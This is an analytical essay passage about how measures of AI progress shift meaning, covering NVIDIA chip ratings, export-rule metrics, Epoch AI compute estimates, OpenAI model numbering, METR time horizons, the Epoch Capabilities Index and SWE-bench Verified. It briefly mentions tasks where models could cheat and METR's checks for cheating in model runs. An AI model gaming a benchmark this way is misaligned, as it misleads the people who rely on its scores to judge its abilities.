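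The forecast also counts only calculations on 32-bit numbers done without GPUs' special AI circuits. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture* rates a 2025 graphics chip at 125 trillion operations per second for ordinary graphics programs, which is already within the range predicted for the final limit. It rates the same chip at 4,000 trillion "AI" operations per second, which is 32 times as many and far above that range.

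### Operations, bits and zeros

An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI models consist mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. The chip multiplies the weights by the model's input and adds the results. Chipmakers rate their products by how many operations a chip could do per second if all its circuits were in constant use.

NVIDIA's H100, its main AI chip of 2022, has 528 Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Each one can do 512 multiplications and 512 additions per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the rating assumes 1.83 billion cycles per second:

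528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion operations per second

The rate also depends on the number format. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, enough for 65,536 patterns. FP4 has only 16 patterns, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take less time to fetch from memory, so chipmakers usually get twice the operations each time they halve the bits. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, another 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

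Sparsity doubles the advertised rate again. A chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero, since they add nothing to a sum. NVIDIA's version works if at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. The chip then skips two multiplications in each group, but the advertised rate still includes all four. Models don't normally have zeros in this pattern, so developers must set some weights to zero and check that the model still works. The rate without skipping is called the dense rate.

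Tensor Cores account for a factor of 4 between the graphics chip's two ratings, the change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for another factor of 4, and sparsity accounts for a factor of 2.

### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain in eight years

In 2024 NVIDIA presented a chart in which AI computing power rises 1,000-fold between 2016 and 2024. The version in Wright (2024), *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory*, shows the number format under each generation of chips. The last column of the table below converts each rate to dense FP16, assuming the rate doubles when the number of bits halves.

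| Generation | Rate on the chart (trillion per second) | Format | Sparsity counted | Rate in dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 19 | FP16 | No | 19 |
| Volta | 130 | FP16 | No | 130 |
| Ampere | 620 | FP16 | Yes | 310 |
| Hopper | 4,000 | FP8 | Yes | 1,000 |
| Blackwell | 20,000 | FP4 | Yes | 2,500 |

The chart does not mention sparsity, but other figures show that its rates include the gain from it. The H100, the chart's Hopper chip, has a dense FP8 rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second, half the rate in the chart. NVIDIA puts Blackwell's dense FP4 rate at 10,000 trillion, which is also half the chart's figure.

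From 19 to 20,000 is a factor of 1,053. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) divides this by 4 for the change from FP16 to FP4, which leaves 263. Removing sparsity halves that to 132. Blackwell also consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package, where the earlier chips on the chart have one:

1,053 = 4 (format) × 2 (sparsity) × 2 (second die) × 66 (everything else)

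A gain of 66 times in eight years is still large, about four times what doubling every two years would give. Part of the gain comes from the move to Tensor Cores between Pascal and Volta, which raised the rate nearly sevenfold, but only for the block multiplications that AI uses. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes Tensor Cores as added alongside the standard units for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, which scientific programs still need.

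The adjustments matter most at the end of the chart. From Hopper to Blackwell, the charted rate rises fivefold, about as fast as in earlier steps. In dense FP16, it rises by a factor of 2.5, and by only 1.25 per die. The chart looks like a steady exponential because each of the last two generations introduced a new number format.

The Next Platform estimates that the price of a GPU rose by a factor of 7.5 over the eight years, from about $5,000 to between $35,000 and $40,000. Dividing 132 by 7.5 gives 17.6 times as many like-for-like operations per dollar, a doubling about every two years. The gain per dollar does not depend on how many dies count as a GPU.

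### Dally's thousandfold gain in ten years

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, had presented a different thousandfold gain at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law* describes it as the improvement in how fast a single GPU runs AI models over a decade. The comparison starts with the K20X, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 1000x Improvement in Single GPU Performance on AI Inference*, and ends with the H100. Dally divided the gain into four factors:

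16 (number format) × 12.5 (more complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

The complex instructions include those for Tensor Cores, which do many multiplications per instruction and so use less energy reading and interpreting instructions.

The chips went from TSMC's "28 nm" process to a version of its "5 nm" process. If those names were lengths, density would have increased 31-fold, but Dally credited the process with a factor of only 2.5. That figure may understate the process's contribution, since greater density also made room for the Tensor Cores.

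The two accounts also differ on how much a change of number format contributes. Dally's account attributes a 16-fold gain to shrinking numbers by a factor of four, from 32 bits to 8. On the 2024 chart, shrinking them by the same factor, from 16 bits to 4, raises the ratings only fourfold. The likely reason for the difference is that a multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so numbers with a quarter of the bits need about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Actual chips do not turn all of that saving into speed, partly because they must also move the numbers around. The share of progress attributed to number formats therefore depends on whether one counts the circuitry saved or the operations gained.

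### How much of the gain from fewer bits is real

An FP4 operation is worth less than an FP16 operation if the model gives worse answers in FP4. NVIDIA says the answers hardly change. At Hot Chips, Tirumala and Wong (2024) showed pictures of a rabbit that an image model generated from the same prompt in both formats. Examples chosen by the manufacturer are weak evidence, but training results are stronger.

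In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion weights trained mostly in FP8. In 2025 NVIDIA's researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in NVFP4, the company's version of FP4, keeping some sensitive layers in 16 bits. The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for the same model trained in FP8. NVIDIA later used NVFP4 for Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights released in 2026.

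NVFP4 actually takes up more than 4 bits per number. With only 16 patterns, it cannot cover both very large and very small weights, so each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor:

4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per number

This explains why NVIDIA advertises about 3.5 times less memory than FP16, instead of 4 times, and about 1.8 times less than FP8.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures the gain without counting operations. It times how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of accuracy. If a format saved time on each step but damaged the training, the system would need more steps, and the measured time would include them.

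NVIDIA reports that in results from late 2025, 512 of its Blackwell Ultra GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, 4.2 times as fast as 512 Hopper GPUs. They were 1.9 times as fast as ordinary Blackwell GPUs in the previous round, when those GPUs did not yet use FP4 for training. The table compares these results with the rated gains over Hopper in FP8.

| System | Gain in dense rate over Hopper | Gain in training speed |
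|---|---|---|
| Blackwell in FP8 | 2.5× | 2.2× |
| Blackwell Ultra in FP4 | 7.5× | 4.2× |

Moving to FP4 on the newer chips tripled the rated speed and nearly doubled the actual speed. This was a clear gain, somewhat over half the size of the rated one, but some of it came from larger memory and better software rather than the new format.

A chart also records a new format in the year the chip is launched, before most developers use it. In past cycles, widespread adoption took three to four years, according to Epoch AI. On that pattern, most developers would not use the format behind the 20,000 trillion operations plotted for 2024 until 2027 or 2028.

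### What counts as one GPU

NVIDIA sells its fastest chips in racks that work as one large computer. The 72 in "GB200 NVL72" is the number of Blackwell chips in the rack, counted as packages. Each package has two dies, so the rack has 144 dies.

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that calling the package one GPU had been a mistake. NVIDIA would count each die as a GPU and name its next rack, built with Rubin chips, Vera Rubin NVL144. The rack would still have 72 packages with two dies each, so the GPU count in the name would double while the numbers of packages and dies stayed the same.

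The new definition also gave the number 576 two meanings. Wright's October 2024 slides describe a network that can connect up to 576 GPUs, counting each package as one GPU. Rubin Ultra NVL576, the rack that Huang announced for 2027, was to have 576 dies in 144 packages.

NVIDIA returned to counting packages in January 2026, when it presented the Rubin rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, also uses that name in its *InferenceX Articles*. The change caused no trouble for customers, who buy whole racks with published specifications. But it affects any figure given "per GPU", such as price, speed or power, because counting dies instead of packages halves each figure.

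### The export rules' measure

American officials needed a limit on chip performance that a manufacturer could not avoid by quoting a different format. The export rules of October 2023 use a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The rules use dense rates and take the highest result among the formats that the chip supports. For the H100, the results are almost identical:

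BF16: 989 × 16 = 15,824

FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding. Both figures are more than three times the limit of 4,800, above which a chip needs a license to be exported to China.

The same formula removes most of the exaggeration from NVIDIA's chart. Pascal scores 19 × 16, or 304, and Blackwell scores 10,000 × 4, or 40,000, about 132 times as much. Blackwell's second die still adds to its score, but the rules also limit performance per unit of die area.

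The score stays the same across formats only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. In Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA raised the dense FP4 rate to 15,000 trillion operations per second but left the FP8 rate at about 5,000 trillion. The chip scores 60,000 in FP4 and about 40,000 in FP8. The rules use the FP4 score, even though the faster FP4 rate doesn't help a customer who trains in FP8.

A chip's usefulness also depends on how fast it can read from memory. NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to stay under the limit, with 148 trillion operations per second in BF16 and a score of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's. But the H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and for some work memory speed matters more than operations per second.

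### Two Epoch estimates for 2026

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does about two operations with each weight. A weight takes up one byte in FP8. The H100 could do 591 operations in the time it needs to read one byte (1,979 divided by 3.35), so it would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory when serving a single user. A company can keep the chip busier by serving hundreds of users at once, because the chip can then use each weight it reads for all of them, but it also needs memory to keep track of every conversation.

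Smaller number formats help however computing power is counted, because a weight with half as many bits takes half as long to read. Fast links between chips also help by letting many chips share one large model. In slides, Wright claimed 12 times the energy efficiency of Hopper for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, and 25 times for a rack with 72. Both figures were projections for one size of request at a fixed response speed.

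Epoch AI changed its own measure for this reason. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their operations per second. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that performance on inference (running a trained model) can improve much more than operations per second suggest.

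In autumn 2026 Epoch published two growth rates that are easy to confuse. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, estimates the growth in the world's total capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools.

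One estimate covers new sales and the other covers everything installed so far, and they use different measures. But Li reports that total capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times over the same year, which allows a comparison on the same chips.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 |
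| Total installed operations per second | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 7.0 |
| Total installed operations per second | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 8.7 |
| Total capacity to run agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 |

New sales and the installed total now grow at almost the same rate, though the total grew faster in earlier years because sales had surged about sixfold in 2023. Nearly all of the gap between 2.5 and 4.6 therefore comes from the unit of measurement. For each 8-bit operation per second, the chips in use in mid-2026 could run 1.77 times as much agent work as those in use a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6).

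Both rates are valid. Someone estimating how many agents the world can run should use 4.6, while 2.6 is closer to what matters for training, because training keeps the arithmetic circuits busier. A forecaster who joined an old series measured in operations to a new one measured in agent capacity would see a sudden acceleration caused only by the change in units.

Software also affects inference speed. SemiAnalysis reports that a program called TileRT produced up to 500 tokens per second for one user on a single Blackwell server, about three times as fast as ordinary software on a whole Blackwell Ultra rack.

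Even a series that counts operations depends on the choice of number format. Epoch AI expresses computing power as a number of H100s, and its table of chip sales counts Google's TPU v4 as 0.14 of an H100, based on 8-bit operations. Google rates the TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats, but the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the TPU v4 equals 0.28 of an H100 in 16-bit operations. Counting in 16-bit operations would raise the total for the chips Epoch lists for the last quarter of 2022 by about 12 percent. Using 8-bit operations therefore makes the early years look slightly smaller and later growth slightly faster.

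The latest sales figures also leave out Rubin, because they end in July 2026, before NVIDIA had recorded any revenue from it. Epoch AI found some signs that growth was slowing, but considered them statistically insignificant and thought they might reflect a lull between chip generations.

### Effective compute

Better methods can also produce the same result with fewer operations. To include them, forecasters use a quantity called effective compute:

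effective compute = operations performed × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is set to 1 in a chosen starting year. If a new training method reaches the same accuracy with half the operations, efficiency rises to 2, and effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

An interactive forecasting model from Epoch AI assumes that efficiency improves by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. The estimate comes from research on computer vision and has an 80 percent interval of 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.0. Over five years, the central rate would give a 100-fold gain, and the ends of the interval 17-fold and 7,500-fold gains. The model then adjusts the rate for more general AI systems, using a poll of Epoch's own staff, and limits how far efficiency can improve.

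For language models, researchers often start from a formula that relates a model's error L to its number of weights N and amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to past training runs. If a new method gives a model the error that the formula predicts for an older design with twice as many weights, researchers treat the new model as if N had doubled. When the gain is large, nobody has trained the older design at the required size, so the efficiency figure depends on the formula holding far beyond the data it was fitted to.

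Effective compute helps estimate how capable a model a given budget could produce, because developers benefit from better methods as well as better chips. It does not describe hardware, and combining gains from methods and chips can lead to double counting. For example, a method that lets a model train in FP4 instead of FP8 raises the number of operations a chip can perform. An analyst who counts those FP4 operations as hardware progress and also credits the method with doubling algorithmic efficiency counts the same improvement twice.

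## AI benchmarks and model numbers that change meaning

OpenAI's model numbers are the closest thing in AI to node names. From GPT-2 through GPT-4, each new whole number came with about 100 times more training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. So readers could learn something about how OpenAI made a model from its number alone, much as they could once learn a chip's gate length from the name "1 µm".

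GPT-5 broke the pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. On the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### GPT-5 and the factor of 100

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

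Around September 2024, AI developers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which reduces the total to about a ninth of what it was.

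Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the number after seeing how good the model was. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5 would be a system combining several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. He was describing a product, and he didn't commit to a particular amount of compute.

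Some readers still took the model number as a sign of scale. According to *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, people mistakenly judged GPT-5 as if OpenAI had greatly increased its compute, and assumed it had cost far more than it did. Because GPT-5 had not used more compute, its results could not show that more compute had stopped helping.

The decimals changed meaning too. If a whole-number step means 100 times as much compute, a step of 0.5 means 10 times as much, and a step of 0.1 means about 1.6 times as much. OpenAI released models numbered 5.1 through 5.5 between November 2025 and mid-2026, and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. Under the old rule, GPT-6.2 would require about 250 times (100^1.2) as much compute as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which gives a factor of about 7.5 over the 15 months from GPT-5's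 release to November 2026.

A forecast of when "GPT-6" would arrive therefore depended on what the forecaster meant by the name. If compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would be due after 2.9 years, in early 2026, and one with 10,000 times in late 2028. If the forecaster meant only a product with that name, it arrived in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

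In September 2025, Epoch AI avoided most of this ambiguity by forecasting training compute, which outsiders can estimate. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI could still choose which model to call GPT-6.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The nonprofit METR evaluates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check most of the answers.

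METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^slope)

GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2.3 hours, meaning it has an even chance of completing a task of that length. Its 80 percent horizon is only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve through those two points has a slope of 0.81 and implies that GPT-5 would succeed on about 27 percent of eight-hour tasks.

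METR's time horizon is an average over quite different tasks. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. METR can therefore change a model's horizon by replacing some tasks of about that length, even though the model stays the same.

### The same models on different tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

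METR scored 14 models again on the new set. The table shows the horizons of six of them in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' time horizons got shorter and newer models' got longer, so the trend became steeper. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's, or 4.7 doublings. On version 1.1, it is 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings. The two models came out 877 days apart, so the doubling time falls from 188 to 148 days, even though neither model changed.

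METR had also switched the software it used to run the tests, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

METR's trend lines for the whole group can be used to separate the effect of newer models from the effect of new tasks. In the table of doubling times below, each column uses one set of tasks and each row covers one period.

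| Models included | Original tasks (days) | Version 1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the original tasks, models since 2024 improved 1.8 times as fast as the trend since 2019. Changing the tasks increased the measured pace since 2024 by another factor of 1.2. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the models, although the shorter periods contain few models and the two columns do not include exactly the same ones. The top-row figures agree partly because METR kept the original scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

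ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had noticed the faster pace before METR changed any tasks. By his estimate, horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically.

### The doubling time of November 2026

By early 2026 models were also becoming too capable for version 1.1 to measure reliably. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few tasks were that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced longer tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They report horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

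Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) compares the new doubling time of 3.6 months with an original one of four months. But METR's original figure was seven months, and four was its estimate for a possible faster trend in 2024. Comparing 3.6 months with four therefore shows almost no change, even though the pace is nearly double that of the original figure.

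A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost exactly what the original tasks gave for models since 2024, so the new tasks are not needed to explain the figure. It also amounts to tenfold growth a year, the rate that the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated after the January revision. However, the November figure would look like a slowdown compared with the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. To settle the matter, METR would need to compare the same models over the same period on both sets of tasks.

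The human times are another source of error. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of those in the new set are estimates. From about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, the correct horizon would be 13.5 hours and the doubling time 5.3 months. (Faisal's "week" is also generous, since 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days.)

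An error that affects all tasks equally distorts the trend much less, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on the chart without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the difference between individual people could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

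Similarly, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. A 20 percent reduction is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the six doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A doubling may also mean different amounts of progress at different points on the chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The easy stretch probably made progress look faster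 in 2023 and 2024, when models were passing through it, but it cannot explain rapid growth beyond 30 minutes.

The change of tasks makes it hard to score even a careful forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast is close to the November figure of 27 hours, but Cotra made it about the older tasks, which could not reliably measure a horizon that long.

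### Putting two tests on one scale

When a test changes, statisticians link the old test to the new one by measuring some of the same things on both. Suppose models A, B and C take an old test and a harder new one, and a later model, D, takes only the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Position on common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 11% | 0 |
| B | 67% | 20% | 1 |
| C | 80% | 33% | 2 |
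| D | Not taken | 80% | 5 |

The calculation uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Model A's odds are 1 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 8 on the new one. Model B's are 2 to 1 and 1 to 4, and Model C's are 4 to 1 and 1 to 2. Each model's odds on the new test are an eighth of its odds on the old one.

If one step on the common scale is a doubling of the odds, the new test is three steps harder, since 2³ is 8. Model D's odds on the new test are 4 to 1, which is two steps above even. Adding the three steps for difficulty puts D at 5, so on the old test it would have odds of 32 to 1 and score about 97 percent.

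A chart that simply joined the two sets of scores would show C and D both at 80 percent and miss three steps of progress. Keeping only the old test would also hide progress eventually. A model one step better than D would score 98 percent on the old test, compared with D's 97, and a few faulty questions could erase that difference. On the new test, it would score 89 percent, compared with D's 80.

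Having three models also makes it possible to check whether one adjustment works for all of them. If the new test had been three steps harder for A but only one step harder for C, the two tests would probably be measuring different skills, and no single adjustment would work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link many tests at once. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. The method assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows:

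score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The example with four models uses this equation with the same α for both tests.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the published scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because their scores would do little to connect the benchmarks.

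The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every C and every D does not change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a language benchmark, to 0 and its α to 1. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5 is almost halfway between the other two, matching its number. At GPT-5, OpenAI's model numbers were still evenly spaced by capability, but no longer by compute.

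This allows a forecast about "GPT-6" that does not depend on which model OpenAI gives that name. Capability rose by 1.05 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so another rise of 1.05 would take 1.9 years, until mid-2027. The model that OpenAI named GPT-6 in 2026 could have made an equal jump only if progress had been about 1.5 times as fast.

Epoch AI also compared the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found large benchmark gains in both. But it measured each jump on the benchmarks that mattered most at the time, so the comparison can't show which jump was larger.

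Ho and colleagues also used the index to test whether progress had accelerated. They found that annual gains nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689. This agrees with the 1.8-fold increase on METR's original tasks and does not depend on METR's choice of tasks. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the same method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none.

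The equation's main weakness is that it describes each model with one number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A company that specializes in skills that many benchmarks test will therefore rank higher than an equally capable company that specializes in skills that few test.

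The set of benchmarks affects the result in other ways:

- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, though nobody has collected any new evidence.
- If every model fails a new benchmark, the scores give little indication of how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.
- Outside developers run their tests with different prompts, tools and amounts of computing, so some differences in score have nothing to do with the models.

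Linked scores can also fail to match performance on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied at the top of the index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on these tasks.

Some forecasters convert the index into hours. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to models with known METR horizons:

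time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives about 181 minutes for GPT-5, between METR's two measurements of 138 and 214. For later models, it can produce a figure in hours without anyone timing a person on a task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from the index with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

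METR's measurements can still be right despite that difference. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work, and an employee's request often depends on knowledge of the project. The converted trend would still have the right slope if the ratio stayed at 33. But Faisal reports that, by Naam's calculation, the gap has roughly tripled since June, so the converted trend also exaggerates how fast models are improving at these companies' work.

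### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, and for about the next 18 months developers commonly used its scores to compare coding models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. It had found tests that rejected correct solutions and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. The faulty tests keep scores below 100 percent, while remembering published solutions can raise them.

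The best models then scored about 80 percent on the old benchmark. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.2 on both, and it scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified and about 56 percent on SWE-bench Pro. A chart that switched from the old scores to the new ones would show a drop of about 24 points even though the model hadn't changed.

Results like GPT-5.2's can link the old benchmark to the new one, but only if other models were also run on both. Once developers stop running the old benchmark, they add no new links, and a company that never ran a model on both can't connect its own older and newer scores. Even a good link doesn't correct the old benchmark's faulty tests. A later model's score of 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro would convert to about 93 percent on the old scale, which the faulty tests might make impossible to reach.

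A saturated test can hide progress, but a change in scoring rules can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the automated tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If a model passes the tests on 60 percent of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those solutions, it scores 30 percent by the maintainers' standard. Switching the benchmark from maintainer review to automated tests would double the same model's score.

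METR's horizons depend on such rules too. Its staff check the models' runs for cheating and change the scores where they find it, so a more lenient policy would give longer horizons. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Despite its faults, SWE-bench Verified let readers check forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 percent by the end of that August. As Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment on tdo's post, the best score was about 64 percent when the scenario appeared and had reached 75 percent by the end of August. The score therefore rose about half as much as predicted. Readers could not have checked a similar forecast for 2027 against official scores, because developers stopped reporting them.

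### Questions settled by a word

Forecasting sites and betting markets settle questions with a resolution rule, set in advance, for what counts as yes. If the rule depends on a name, whoever controls the name can decide the answer. OpenAI could settle "Will GPT-6 come out in 2026?" by calling a model GPT-6, just as Intel could meet part of its "five nodes in four years" goal by announcing five names.

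In a larger example, President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. On the same day, the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

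Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A forecaster in 2025 might have been asked whether the White House would sign an agreement on superintelligence before 2027, and put the chance at 5 percent because such systems seemed far off. The literal answer is yes, so the forecaster would score badly without having been wrong about the technology. A count of federal documents containing the word would also jump in October 2026, but the jump would not measure what AI could do.

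A rule tied to the legal definition would have survived this relabeling, because the order left the definition alone. One tied to a measurement is safer still. For example, a forecaster could ask:

"By the end of 2027, will METR report a 50 percent time horizon of at least 200 hours for a publicly available model, using the tasks and scoring rules of November 2026?"

This question fixes the tasks, the success rate and the scoring, so neither a new model number from OpenAI nor an agency's new word for AI can change the answer. At the current pace of tenfold growth a year, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would pass 200 hours before the end of 2027.

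The rule still needs a provision for a test that saturates or disappears, since METR's tasks have already changed twice. It could allow results from a new task set if at least three models had taken both sets and their scores gave a consistent conversion. Otherwise, the question would be void. The rule should also say whether the central estimate is enough or the whole 95 percent interval must lie above 200 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the central estimate was 12 hours and the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours.
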